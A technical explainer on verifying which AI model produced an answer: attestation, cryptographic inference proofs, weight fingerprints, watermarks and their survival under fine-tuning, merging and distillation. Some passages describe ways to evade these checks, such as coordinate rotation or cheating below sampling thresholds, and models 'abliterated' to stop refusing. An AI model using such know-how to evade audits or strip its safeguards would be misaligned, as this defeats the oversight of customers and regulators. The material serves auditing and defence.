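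A two-dimensional example shows how to check an output. Suppose that normalisation leaves two numbers, a and b, with a² + b² = 1, and that the last layer multiplies a by 3 and leaves b alone. Every output (u, v) then satisfies u²/9 + v² = 1. The output (1.8, 0.8) fits, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If another model's last layer multiplied a by 2 instead, its outputs would satisfy u²/4 + v² = 1. For (1.8, 0.8), the left side of that equation is 1.45, so the output can't have come from the second model.

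In tests on four open-weight models, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other model's ellipse. The signature even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it. The verifier needs only one generated token to identify the model and doesn't need to know the prompt.

The verifier needs the parameters of the final layers, which the developer of a closed model would have to share. The verifier also needs at least as many log-probabilities for a single token as the model has internal dimensions, which is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. A service that returns log-probabilities may give only a few at a time, so the verifier might have to collect them over many queries.

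Finlayson and colleagues call the signature forgery-resistant because working out a secret ellipse from outputs takes so much money and computing time. They estimate that collecting enough outputs would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. For the larger model, the calculation would then take thousands of years with their software. This doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone can get the ellipse from the model file. A provider could also save genuine log-probabilities and piece them together into an answer the model never gave.

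The ellipse depends only on the model's final layers. If a host fine-tuned only earlier layers, as many LoRA set-ups do, the altered model's outputs would still lie on the original ellipse. The signature can therefore be extremely good at separating versions with different final layers, but it cannot separate versions that share them.

Fall Risk AI, a company with patents pending in this area, makes broader claims about the geometry of a model's activations (its internal values as it runs). *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* (Coslett, 2026) describes a structural identity that is specific to each model and stable under further training, along with other traits that are less distinctive or less stable. Its main cross-section covers 22 models, a small sample for claims about neural networks in general, and the evidence comes from the company.

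### What a match shows

A close match between two models' weights is strong evidence that they have a common origin, provided that unrelated models rarely match as closely. The match doesn't show which model came first, because the similarity is symmetric, and both could descend from a third model. Release dates and training records can often establish the direction of descent.

A match is weaker evidence of the exact version. When used to find a fine-tuned model's parent, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool may report a tie between Mistral-7B v0.1 and v0.3 because the two are so similar. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't determine which of two related models is closer to a third.

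Similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour either. Nous-Hermes-Llama-2-7B has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with Llama-2-7B, but its makers trained it to follow instructions, whereas the original mostly continues whatever text it receives. Conversely, the small network behaved identically after the swap, although its first layers scored only 0.13. A customer who cares about safety or quality therefore has to test the model's behaviour separately, even after confirming its ancestry. Except for the ellipse signature, these checks examine a copy that the verifier can open, which may not be the one answering customers.

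## Proof that particular weights produced an answer

To check the copy that answers customers, a verifier needs evidence from the computation itself. A provider can run the model on a chip that signs a report about the software it has loaded, or attach a mathematical proof to the answer. A customer can check either kind of evidence without holding the weights, which a verifier would need to recompute logged answers.

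### Hardware attestation

A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a protected mode of a processor that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the machine, including from the people who administer it. Some GPUs now have such a mode, so a provider can run a large language model entirely inside protected hardware. *Attestation* is the procedure for showing an outsider what is running there:

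1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. These hashes are the *measurements*.
2. The customer's software sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip puts the measurements and the random number in a report, and signs the report with a private key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the expected values. The random number shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one.

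On a typical server, the main processor's report covers the program, and a second report shows that the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode. The customer should also check that the first report includes the key that encrypts their connection. Otherwise a dishonest host could show a real report from one machine and send answers from another.

Servers usually load the weights as data after the program has started, so the basic measurements identify the program but not the model. One solution is for the program to hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the report. The report then ties the connection to a particular program and set of weights, which gives the customer good evidence for the computation claim. But a measurement is only a hash, so somebody still has to read the program's source code, confirm that it compiles to the measured version, and check that it doesn't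 forward difficult requests to another server.

The main advantage of attestation is that it typically slows the model by only a few percent on recent NVIDIA GPUs. The model runs as usual, and most of the extra work is encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU. The provider can keep its ordinary arithmetic, random sampling and long prompts, all of which are difficult to handle with mathematical proofs.

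In return, the customer has to trust the company that made the chip. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels (clues such as timing that can reveal a secret). Anyone who stole a suitable signing key could sign reports about software that never ran. Researchers have also repeatedly broken protections of this kind when they had physical access to the machine, and the provider under suspicion often has that access.

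### How a proof can be quick to check

A cryptographic proof avoids this dependence on the chip. It involves four stages:

1. *Commitment.* The provider publishes a short value that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. *Execution.* The provider runs those weights on the customer's prompt and keeps the intermediate values.
3. *Proof.* The provider uses the weights and the intermediate values to build a file showing that the calculation was correct.
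4. *Verification.* The customer's software checks the file against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) expresses the statement to be proved as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the answer, F is the exact calculation, W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, and r is the seed for any random choices.

A verifier can check billions of multiplications without repeating them, as a small example shows. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a provider claims the last entry is 51. The verifier picks a random vector, say (2, 3), and multiplies it by B to get (28, 38), then multiplies that result by A to get (104, 236). Multiplying the original vector by the claimed product gives (104, 239) instead, so the claim is false.

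The verifier checks the product of the two matrices without multiplying them together. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while the full product takes about 69 billion. If the verifier draws each entry of the vector at random from 2 billion possible numbers, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing.

The provider must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew the vector would be (2, 3), it could add 3 to the first entry of a row and subtract 2 from the second, and the errors would cancel. Proof systems therefore require the provider to commit to its intermediate values first. The software then computes the random numbers by hashing those commitments, so changing any value also changes the random numbers. This lets the provider build the proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

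Real systems have to cover every step of the model, and the customer can't multiply by B because the weights are secret. These systems express the steps as equations, combine the equations using random numbers, and use the commitment to confirm the few values the verifier needs. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is a *zero-knowledge* proof.

### FlashProve

The best-documented attempt to do this for a very large model is FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and other institutions. Anthropic announced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026). The test model was a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick published by a third party. It has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the work needed to produce a proof depends mainly on the smaller number.

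Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Proof for one request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Commitment data the customer downloads once | 6.5 MB |
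| Verifying a proof | 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, or 21 with one |

The provider eventually has to make a new commitment, apparently because each batch uses up some of the random values that hide the weights in the commitment. Solberg reports a limit of 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

Proving speed also depends on these batches. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system reaches 111 tokens per second with 24 requests at once, but only 17 with a single request. A full batch takes almost four minutes and a single request about one minute, so a customer would read the answer before receiving the proof. The proof would be several thousand times larger than the text.

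Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model with vLLM, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison is with prompt processing, in which the model reads a finished text all at once. Writing an answer token by token normally takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio would probably be lower if compared with the total GPU time needed to serve a customer. It would still be far too high for most everyday requests.

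Earlier systems were much slower. VerInf, for example, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The startup Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but it hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* calls these alpha results and gives a limit of 16,000 tokens, which would be much more useful than FlashProve's 1,024.

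### What a FlashProve proof covers

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens the system processes, including the prompt. In the main benchmark, each proof covered a window of 1,024 tokens but confirmed only one generated token, the one that came next. At that setting, the system takes almost four minutes to confirm 24 generated tokens, one for each request in a batch of 24.

FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, and Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to FlashProve's speed. Solberg points out that this option uses a looser standard than requiring every token to be the model's top choice. The check also doesn't confirm that the reply is complete, because a provider could cut a reply short and prove the shortened version.

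The limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most real conversations and coding agents. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae adds that the time needed to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights, a risk the prototype doesn't address.

A proof's strength also depends on the software that checks it. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound (it won't accept false statements, except with negligible probability) and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the C++ program. Help Net Security also reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The prover, the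 program that produces proofs, has no formal guarantee either, but this is less worrying for customers because a faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false proof. It could still fail to prove a true statement or leak information about the weights.

### Why 192 ordinary replies failed

FlashProve covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof system needs a calculation with one correct result for each input. Ordinary floating-point results can differ even with the same weights and prompt, because of the rounding differences that also complicate recomputation.

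The designers therefore replace the floating-point model with an integer version that follows fixed rounding rules. Proof systems also do their arithmetic modulo a prime number, so totals wrap around when they get too large. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. Solberg warns that a cheat could exploit this to satisfy an equation that is false in ordinary arithmetic. Sable, the proof system Solberg presents, therefore limits the size of the numbers in every step.

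Rounding changes some of the tokens a model outputs. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model ranked a different next token first from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout with probability 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 1,000. The real rate may be lower, since a model probably gives its top-ranked token a higher probability in text it generated than in an encyclopedia.

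Even so, the strict rule rejected every ordinary reply tested. Researchers compared 192 stored replies from conventional floating-point software with the integer model's top choices, and according to Ticong, none matched at every token. The researchers did not build full cryptographic proofs, but a proof of an exact match would have been impossible for any of these replies. A customer who treated a missing proof as evidence of substitution would have wrongly accused the provider every time.

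Random sampling makes the problem worse. FlashProve's strict rule assumes deterministic decoding, in which the model always outputs the highest-scoring token, but a provider that samples will often return a different one.

A provider can either serve the integer model itself, so that its answers and proofs agree, or use the looser rule, which accepts tokens close enough to the top choice. Ticong notes that acceptance under the looser rule depends on the verifier's limits and doesn't establish how the text was generated. If the limits are generous, tokens from a similar but cheaper model might often fall within them, so the verifier would need to know how often likely substitutes pass.

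Song raises another problem for providers that keep their weights secret. Whether the integer model agrees with the served answer depends on hidden internal values, so each failure to produce a proof leaks a little information about them, even if the proofs themselves leak none.

### Sable's exact proofs

Sable requires the provider to serve the integer model, and proves more about each reply. A valid proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule and random sampling. The sampling seed depends on a number from the customer, so the provider can't try many seeds and keep the answer it prefers.

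Solberg proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU, and one of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. The shorter proof cost about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Sable's own serving software. This ratio isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's because the models, hardware and baselines differ.

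Customers would notice the switch to an integer model more than the proof itself. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice of token as the 16-bit version at only 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The loss was smaller on standard tests, where two Qwen3 models dropped by at most 1.7 percentage points on a general knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve's developers ran no such tests, so it isn't clear how much ability Llama 4 Maverick loses in its integer form.

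Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. This doesn't matter for an open-weight model, but a company like Anthropic couldn't use Sable in its present form to prove Claude's answers to the public. A proof for 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B is about 135 MiB, which is easier for an auditor to handle than for someone with a phone.

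### Checking a random sample of the computation

Providers could avoid much of the computation that proofs require by proving only some of the steps behind an answer. The provider first commits to all the intermediate values, and a hash of that commitment then determines which steps it has to prove. Providers could separately save computation by proving only some of their answers.

Song, an independent researcher, applies this method to ordinary floating-point models in FlashProve-Next. The serving software runs as usual, with small additions that record the numbers passing between its parts. For each sampled step, the proof calculates the expected output from the recorded inputs and allows only for that step's rounding error. This keeps rounding errors from building up through the model, so an honest provider should pass without switching to integer arithmetic. In tests on five models, Song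 found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplications and similar calculations.

With FlashProve-Next, the provider can commit to its hidden system prompt and sampling rule as well as its weights. The customer could then confirm that the provider used the committed prompt without learning what it was, whereas verifiers in the other two systems need the whole input to check an answer.

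However, sampling can miss a small fault. If the faulty parts of a computation account for a fraction σ of its total compute, the chance that k random samples all miss them is (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default, σ is 0.5 and the verifier draws 105 samples from each of three pools, so the chance of missing such a fault in one pool is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The chance has to be this small because a dishonest provider could privately build one faulty record after another until the samples happened to miss the faults. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in 2 trillion.

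Cheating below the threshold σ may go undetected. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response. Song argues that common forms of cheating are much cruder. For example, if a service sends one request in five to a cheaper model, every step behind each of those answers is wrong, so their proofs should fail. A customer worried about subtler mixing can lower σ to 0.1, but this requires 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

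FlashProve-Next is also the least mature of the three systems. Song reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in a mode with weaker error guarantees than the default. This faster version still lacks a mathematical proof that it is zero-knowledge. A test with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model took 1.49 seconds, but it covered a narrower statement and revealed the weights it checked.

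Simpler designs use random sampling instead of zero-knowledge proofs. The provider commits to its intermediate values, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the answer back to the prompt. This can reduce proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The security argument relies on dissimilar models having clearly different intermediate values, which has been shown experimentally but not proved mathematically. Such proofs are better suited to repeated audits, where a cheating provider has many chances to be caught and penalised, than to disputes over one answer.

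| System | What a valid proof shows | What stays hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | The committed integer model favours the checked tokens, under the chosen rule | The weights, but not the architecture | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of prompt processing |
| Sable | The committed integer model gives the whole reply exactly | Weights are at risk after about 19,000 proofs | 41 to 50 times the computing time, and proofs of 106 to 477 MiB |
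| FlashProve-Next | Faults and rule-breaking tokens stay below set shares, 50% by default | By design, the weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning | 450 GPU seconds for a very small model |
| Revealing random intermediate values | The revealed steps are consistent with the commitment | Values that the provider doesn't reveal | Milliseconds to prove, but a weaker guarantee |

With open-weight models, customers can avoid most of this overhead by doing part of the work themselves. In *Maverick*, a method unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, the customer's computer delegates matrix–vector multiplications to a server and checks the results. According to *Maverick* (2026), the server does no work beyond running the model, and peak memory use was about 7 GB in the Llama 4 experiments. However, the customer has to run special software, which is a lot of effort for someone who only wants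 to use a chatbot.

### From the commitment to the name

Suppose that a customer pays for model X and receives an answer with a valid proof. To conclude that X produced the answer, the customer needs three premises:

1. The proof system is sound and the verifier's software is correct.
2. The proof covers the customer's prompt and the whole answer.
3. The commitment is to X's weights.

The first two premises tie the answer to the weights the provider committed to. Only the third is about X, and no proof of this kind can establish it. A provider could commit to a small, cheap model, advertise the commitment as X's, and send a valid proof with every answer. Attestation has the same limitation, because a signed report can contain a hash of the weights but can't prove that the hash belongs to the model the customer is billed for.

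For an open-weight model, the customer may be able to check, without trusting the hosting company, that the provider's commitment matches the published weights. Sable's commitment is a hash that anyone can recompute. An auditor downloads the published checkpoint, runs Sable's conversion program, and compares the result with the provider's commitment. FlashProve's commitment contains secret random values, so outsiders can't recompute it from the weights alone.

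For a closed model, someone has to vouch for the commitment. Ticong advises customers to get it from a trusted party other than the service they are checking. A developer could publish it in a signed record alongside the model card. This would protect customers against a dishonest reseller, but not against a developer who publishes a commitment to the wrong weights.

Evaluators can get around this problem if they care more about the model's behaviour than its name. An outside laboratory could demand proofs for the answers it receives during a safety test and publish its results with the commitment. Customers who later receive proofs against the same commitment know that the tested weights also produced their answers, whatever the developer calls the model. A regulator could similarly keep a list of approved commitments.

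This works only if the evaluator tests the version that the proofs cover. Most published scores come from floating-point models, while a FlashProve or Sable commitment covers an integer version that sometimes outputs different words. The developer or the laboratory would have to rerun the safety tests on the integer model, and customers would have to receive answers from that model too.

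## What survives fine-tuning, merging and quantization

A hash, commitment or proof tied to one checkpoint should stop matching once anyone changes the weights. A lineage test should still match, because the changed model descends from the original. If a host serves a 4-bit copy of model X, a customer who paid for the exact checkpoint needs a check that detects the change, while a developer enforcing X's licence needs one that still identifies the copy as derived from X.

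Besides being fine-tuned and quantized, models are commonly pruned or merged. *Pruning* removes weights that seem to contribute little, usually by setting them to zero. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them.

### Cards, hashes and sampling watermarks

A model card describes the checkpoint its developer tested. If somebody fine-tunes the model, the card's benchmark scores no longer apply and its account of the training data is incomplete. Whoever changed the model can write a new card, but Help Net Security warns that a card may describe a modified copy of another model as trained from scratch.

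Neither a hash nor the commitments used in cryptographic proofs can show whether a host rounded the weights slightly or replaced the whole model.

Sampling watermarks disappear even from an unaltered model if somebody runs it without the developer's sampler.

### Watermarks trained into the weights

Trained-in watermarks last longer. Hwang and colleagues altered watermarked versions of four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, then measured z over 1,000 French prompts. They used the common threshold of z = 4 (about 3 false positives in 100,000). The results for Llama-3.1-8B were typical:

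| Change to the marked model | Standard, δ = 4 | Standard, δ = 2 | Near-tie, δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.39 | 31.11 | 31.77 |
| 8-bit weights | 102.72 | 31.39 | 31.94 |
| 4-bit weights | 104.27 | 33.07 | 32.97 |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda method) | 47.84 | 24.08 | 23.48 |
| Half the weights pruned (SparseGPT method) | 46.03 | 22.36 | 20.81 |
| One pass of fine-tuning on French chats | 10.72 | 8.05 | 10.05 |

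Quantization barely affected the marks, and pruning weakened them but left them detectable. Fine-tuning weakened them most in this model. It cut the strongest mark's z-score by nine-tenths, to just above that of the near-tie mark, which harms the model's French far less. All three marks were still detectable. Because the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, about 160 prompts should be enough to detect the near-tie mark after fine-tuning.

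French was the marked language, so this was a harder test than fine-tuning on English, but the training was light. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes similar robustness tests, with training on roughly the same number of tokens from each of four datasets. For one of them, a set of mathematics problems, training used 38,400 samples in batches of 64, or 600 updates to the weights. Even at 1,000 tokens per sample, that would be less than 40 million tokens. Results from training on this scale don't show that a watermark would survive the billions of tokens a company might use to build a new product.

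Trigger marks are less dependable. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) compared identification methods on 48 modified models from six families. Secret prompts drew the trained response 52.1% of the time with Instructional Fingerprinting and 58.3% with Chain & Hash, which links its prompts and responses cryptographically. Methods that examined the models' weights or internal values identified the right family every time. Identifying the family was an easier task, because a random guess would be right 17% of the time, whereas a model is very unlikely to produce a secret response by accident.

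Spreading a mark over many answers seems to help it survive. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes an owner's identifier as a string of bits, with enough redundancy to recover it if some are wrong. Nearly all the bits survived fine-tuning on each of three public instruction datasets, in three model families. Pruning did more damage as the share of removed weights rose from 10% to 40%, especially when the weights were chosen at random.

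The method of pruning can matter more than the amount. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that its mark succeeded 72% of the time after pruning that removed 20% of the weights but spared those most important to performance. The rate fell below 30% with two cruder methods that removed only 5% of the weights. *EverTracer* also gives each model a score, and after every type of pruning, marked models outscored unmarked ones at least 74% of the time. With that much overlap, a threshold low enough to catch most marked models would also flag many unmarked ones, so the paper's description of the signal as strong and reliable is generous.

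### LeaFBench

Each of these studies altered its own models in its own way. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built LeaFBench to compare methods on the same models, without adding any marks. It has 149 models from seven families, with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Each method compares every model with 13 originals, 1,937 pairs in total, to determine which pairs are related.

The percentages for each type of change show how often a derivative outscored an unrelated model, so guessing would give 50%. The "found" column gives the share of all derivatives that a method detected when its threshold allowed 1% false positives.

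| Method | Found | After fine-tuning | After quantization | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation curves (weights) | 99.2% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| HuRef (weights) | 94.3% | 98.4% | 100% | 98.5% |
| REEF (internal values) | 63.4% | 84.3% | 85.1% | 93.6% |
| Equality test (answers) | 35.6% | 50.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| LLMmap (answers) | 25.3% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| TRAP (answers) | 22.7% | 61.9% | 74.3% | 67.0% |

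TRAP searches for a string of text that makes the original give a chosen answer, then checks whether the suspect gives it too.

The methods that compare weights did best by far, although the "found" column makes them look better than they are. Only 52 of the 149 models have altered weights. Another 13 are the originals, and the remaining 84 are originals running with different system prompts, sampling settings, retrieved documents or added noise. Comparing weights can hardly fail on those 84, because their weights are unchanged.

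Overall accuracy is misleading too, because about 86% of the pairs are unrelated and a method that always answered "unrelated" would be right that often. REEF's accuracy of 89.2% is only slightly higher, and the equality test has the same accuracy as REEF despite missing nearly two-thirds of the derivatives.

The methods that examine answers did little better than guessing after fine-tuning. This is a weakness in LLMmap and TRAP, which look for traits that should persist, but not really in the equality test, which is meant to detect changes to a model. A customer checking for an exact match would want a fine-tuned copy to look different.

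Quantization probably does less damage than the quantization column suggests. All nine quantized models are copies of instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, but six of the 13 originals are base models without that training. Many of the comparisons therefore reflect the effects of both instruction tuning and quantization. TRAP's scores were 50% to 71% when the original was a base model and 78% to 89% when it was instruction-tuned. Shao and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to base models' more random answers.

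### Comparing reactions to typing errors

A newer method gets somewhat more out of text alone. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, start from the idea that a fine-tuned model may word its answers differently but still react to a garbled prompt much as its parent does. They send both models four programming prompts, plus four versions of each with some adjacent letters swapped, and collect ten answers to each version. They convert the answers to vectors and calculate how each garbled prompt shifts the average answer. The score is

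τ = average of (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄)

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the two models' shifts for garbled prompt i, scaled to the same length, and r̄ and s̄ are each model's average shift. Subtracting the averages removes any reaction that a model has to every garbled prompt. What remains is large if the two models react alike to the same errors.

On LeaFBench, derivatives outscored unrelated models 77.6% of the time. When Han and colleagues shuffled the garbled prompts so that the shifts no longer corresponded, this fell to 49.4%, which confirms that the signal comes from matching shifts. But at a 1% false positive rate, the method found only 40.3% of derivatives. A developer could use it to decide which services to investigate, but a negative result would be weak evidence that a service isn't running a derivative.

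### Refusal vectors

A verifier who can run the suspect model and record its internal values has better options. Xu and Sheng use the difference between how a model represents harmful and harmless requests. They run about 5,000 of each through the model and average the internal values at the last token. For each layer, they compute

r = (h − s) / ‖h − s‖

where h is the average for harmful requests, s is the average for harmless ones, and ‖h − s‖ is the length of the difference. Averaging r over the middle 90% of layers gives the *refusal vector*, and the verifier compares two models by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

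Xu and Sheng tested popular derivatives of seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Quantized copies scored 0.97 to 0.99 against their originals. Versions fine-tuned with LoRA scored 0.80 to 0.96, other fine-tuned versions 0.68 to 0.93, and merged models 0.67 to 0.79. In a larger test, the method picked the right family for all 76 derivatives. A pruned Llama scored only about 0.3 against other descendants of the same model.

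The 28 pairs formed from eight unrelated models all scored 0.031 or lower, so a threshold of 0.2 produced no false positives. The sample is small, but every score was well below the threshold.

However, the low scores may have little to do with refusal. The 28 pairs had an average absolute similarity of about 0.012, the same as two random directions would give in 4,096 dimensions, the size that Llama 3 8B uses. Unrelated models store information in unrelated coordinate systems, so almost any internal direction should differ between them, while derivatives inherit their parent's coordinates. If this is why the method works, somebody could defeat it by rotating a model's coordinates, without changing the model's answers. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they didn't test attacks aimed at their fingerprint.

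### Why weight comparisons last longest

The strongest evidence on heavy fine-tuning comes from the independence tests by Zhu and colleagues. They tested 21 models, including 12 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. One of these, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself. That is roughly 20,000 times the upper estimate for the light fine-tuning used to test watermarks. The tests still gave extremely small p-values for every related pair.

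A little geometry helps to explain this. Let W be the original weights and Δ the total change from fine-tuning. If Δ points in a direction unrelated to W, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is

1 / √(1 + (‖Δ‖/‖W‖)²)

A change one-tenth as large as the original weights gives a similarity of 0.995, and a change as large as the weights gives 0.71. Unrelated large models score close to zero, so a verifier can link a modified model to its original long after it has started to behave differently.

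HuRef and the standard-deviation curves made no ranking errors in six of the seven model families on LeaFBench. In the seventh, TinyLlama, derivatives outscored unrelated models 94% of the time with HuRef and 88% with the curves. The benchmark groups models by type of change, not by amount of training, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning either method can withstand.

Cisco's kit found every fine-tuned and quantized copy in its tests, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. It had trouble with extreme architecture changes and with vocabularies rebuilt before further training. Cisco considers these fundamental limits of comparing two models' weights.

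Some pruned models are still recognisable after their shape has changed. Zhu and colleagues' test for disguised models identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1-8B to initialise each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The test also worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, because the other layers still matched.

### What merging does to evidence of each parent

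People usually merge models that share an ancestor. Averaging two unrelated models normally ruins both, because their hidden units are in different orders. Suppose that two developers fine-tune the same base model, B, producing B + a and B + c. The average of their weights is

B + a/2 + c/2

The merged model keeps the base model's contribution intact, so comparing it with B should still find a clear match. Each parent's changes are halved and mixed with the other's. If those changes, a and c, are equally large and unrelated, the merged model's total change has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each. A verifier who has B and both parents can measure this by subtracting B from each model. Without B, the large component that the parents share hides most of the difference between them.

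Liu and colleagues write that weight-based fingerprints are typically weak after merging unless their designers allow for it, yet both weight-based methods in LeaFBench scored at least 98.5% on merged models. The discrepancy may arise because LeaFBench assigns each merged model to one family, so a method only has to recognise the family. That is much easier than identifying which two members of the family were merged.

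A merged model descends from both parents under Cisco's definition, so a tool that reports only the closest match will omit one of them. That matters if the parents have different licences.

Some developers combine whole layers from different models instead of averaging. A single score for the entire model could then be low even though some layers are close copies. Testing each layer separately avoids this. Zhu and colleagues used this method to find layers that StripedHyena-7B shares with Mistral-7B, even though the two models have different architectures.

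A trained-in watermark is part of the changes to one parent's weights, so averaging that parent with an unmarked relative should weaken it. If the excess of green tokens halved, z would halve too, and the verifier would need four times as many answers to restore it. But halving the change in the weights may not halve the excess of green tokens, and Hwang and colleagues did not test merging. Some trigger marks, such as MergePrint, are designed to survive merging.

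### A lineage match after the safeguards are gone

LeaFBench's true derivatives include "abliterated" versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, modified to stop them refusing harmful requests. In both families, HuRef and the standard-deviation curves scored every derivative above every unrelated model, so they correctly matched the abliterated copies to the originals. It would be wrong to infer from this match that the originals' safety results still apply to the copies.

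The refusal vector is more sensitive to this kind of change. Two versions of Llama 3 8B with weakened refusals scored 0.47 and 0.50, well above the threshold for a family match but lower than ordinary fine-tuned models. Xu and Sheng suggest treating such a drop as a sign of tampering, but it would be ambiguous, since the pruned Llama scored even lower against its relatives. A high score wouldn't guarantee that the safeguards still worked either, because the calculation keeps only the direction of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, not its length.

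Fine-tuning can also undermine safeguards unintentionally. beSpacific's *Finetuning Activates Verbatim Recall of Copyrighted Books in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Xinyue Liu, Niloofar Mireshghallah, Jane Ginsburg and Tuhin Chakrabarty. They trained models to expand plot summaries into full text, an ordinary task for a commercial writing tool. This training bypassed the protections developers rely on to stop models from reproducing copyrighted books verbatim.

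An evaluator therefore has to test the fine-tuned, merged or quantized checkpoint itself. Knowing its lineage can still help the evaluator choose tests, because a backdoor or other flaw found in the original may have survived.

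## What survives distillation

Distillation makes a model's origin hardest to trace. A fine-tuned or quantized copy still has its parent's weights in some form, but a student can start from any weights and learn only from the teacher's answers. If a company trained a Llama model on text that Claude wrote, the student might write code much as Claude does, yet an independence test with access to both sets of weights would correctly find no common origin. Liu and colleagues say distillation typically defeats fingerprints taken from the weights.

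Under Cisco's definition, the student is still a descendant if the distillation was formal. To show this descent, a verifier needs evidence that can pass from teacher to student through text.

### How a watermark reaches the student

A sampling watermark can do this by accident. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained models on watermarked text and found traces of the watermark in the models' predictions. They call such text "radioactive". The red-green scheme makes a teacher favour certain tokens after certain others, and a student that learns to predict the teacher's text learns a little of this preference.

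The trace is faint, and the ordinary detector usually misses it in the student's answers. In the main experiments, each green list depended on the two preceding tokens, and the lists for different pairs were unrelated. The student can therefore show the bias only after pairs that appeared in the marked text it was trained on. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which makes about a billion possible pairs. The training set contained about 14 million tokens, so it covered at most about 1.4% of those pairs, though common ones come up often.

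The test that Sander and colleagues designed concentrates on the pairs most likely to show the bias:

1. The teacher's developer generates watermarked text of the kind the student probably learned from.
2. With access to the student's weights, the developer feeds this text through the student and records which token it would choose next at each point. With text access only, the developer sends prompts and collects the answers.
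3. The developer counts the green tokens. In the text-only version, only tokens that follow pairs common in the marked text count.
4. The developer leaves out repeated sequences, and any pair that already appeared in the marked text the student was reading.
5. A p-value shows how often an uncontaminated model would produce so many green tokens.

Step 4 matters because the prompts are marked, so a model that repeats phrases from them will look marked too. Without this step, models that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10^−30 in the text-only test, so a developer who skipped it could falsely accuse almost anyone of training on marked text.

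### How much marked text the test needs

Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, then used them to fine-tune Llama-1-7B, which Meta had trained on different data. They varied the share of watermarked text in the fine-tuning set. The results depended on whether the teacher's developer had kept a record of what it generated for the student's developer:

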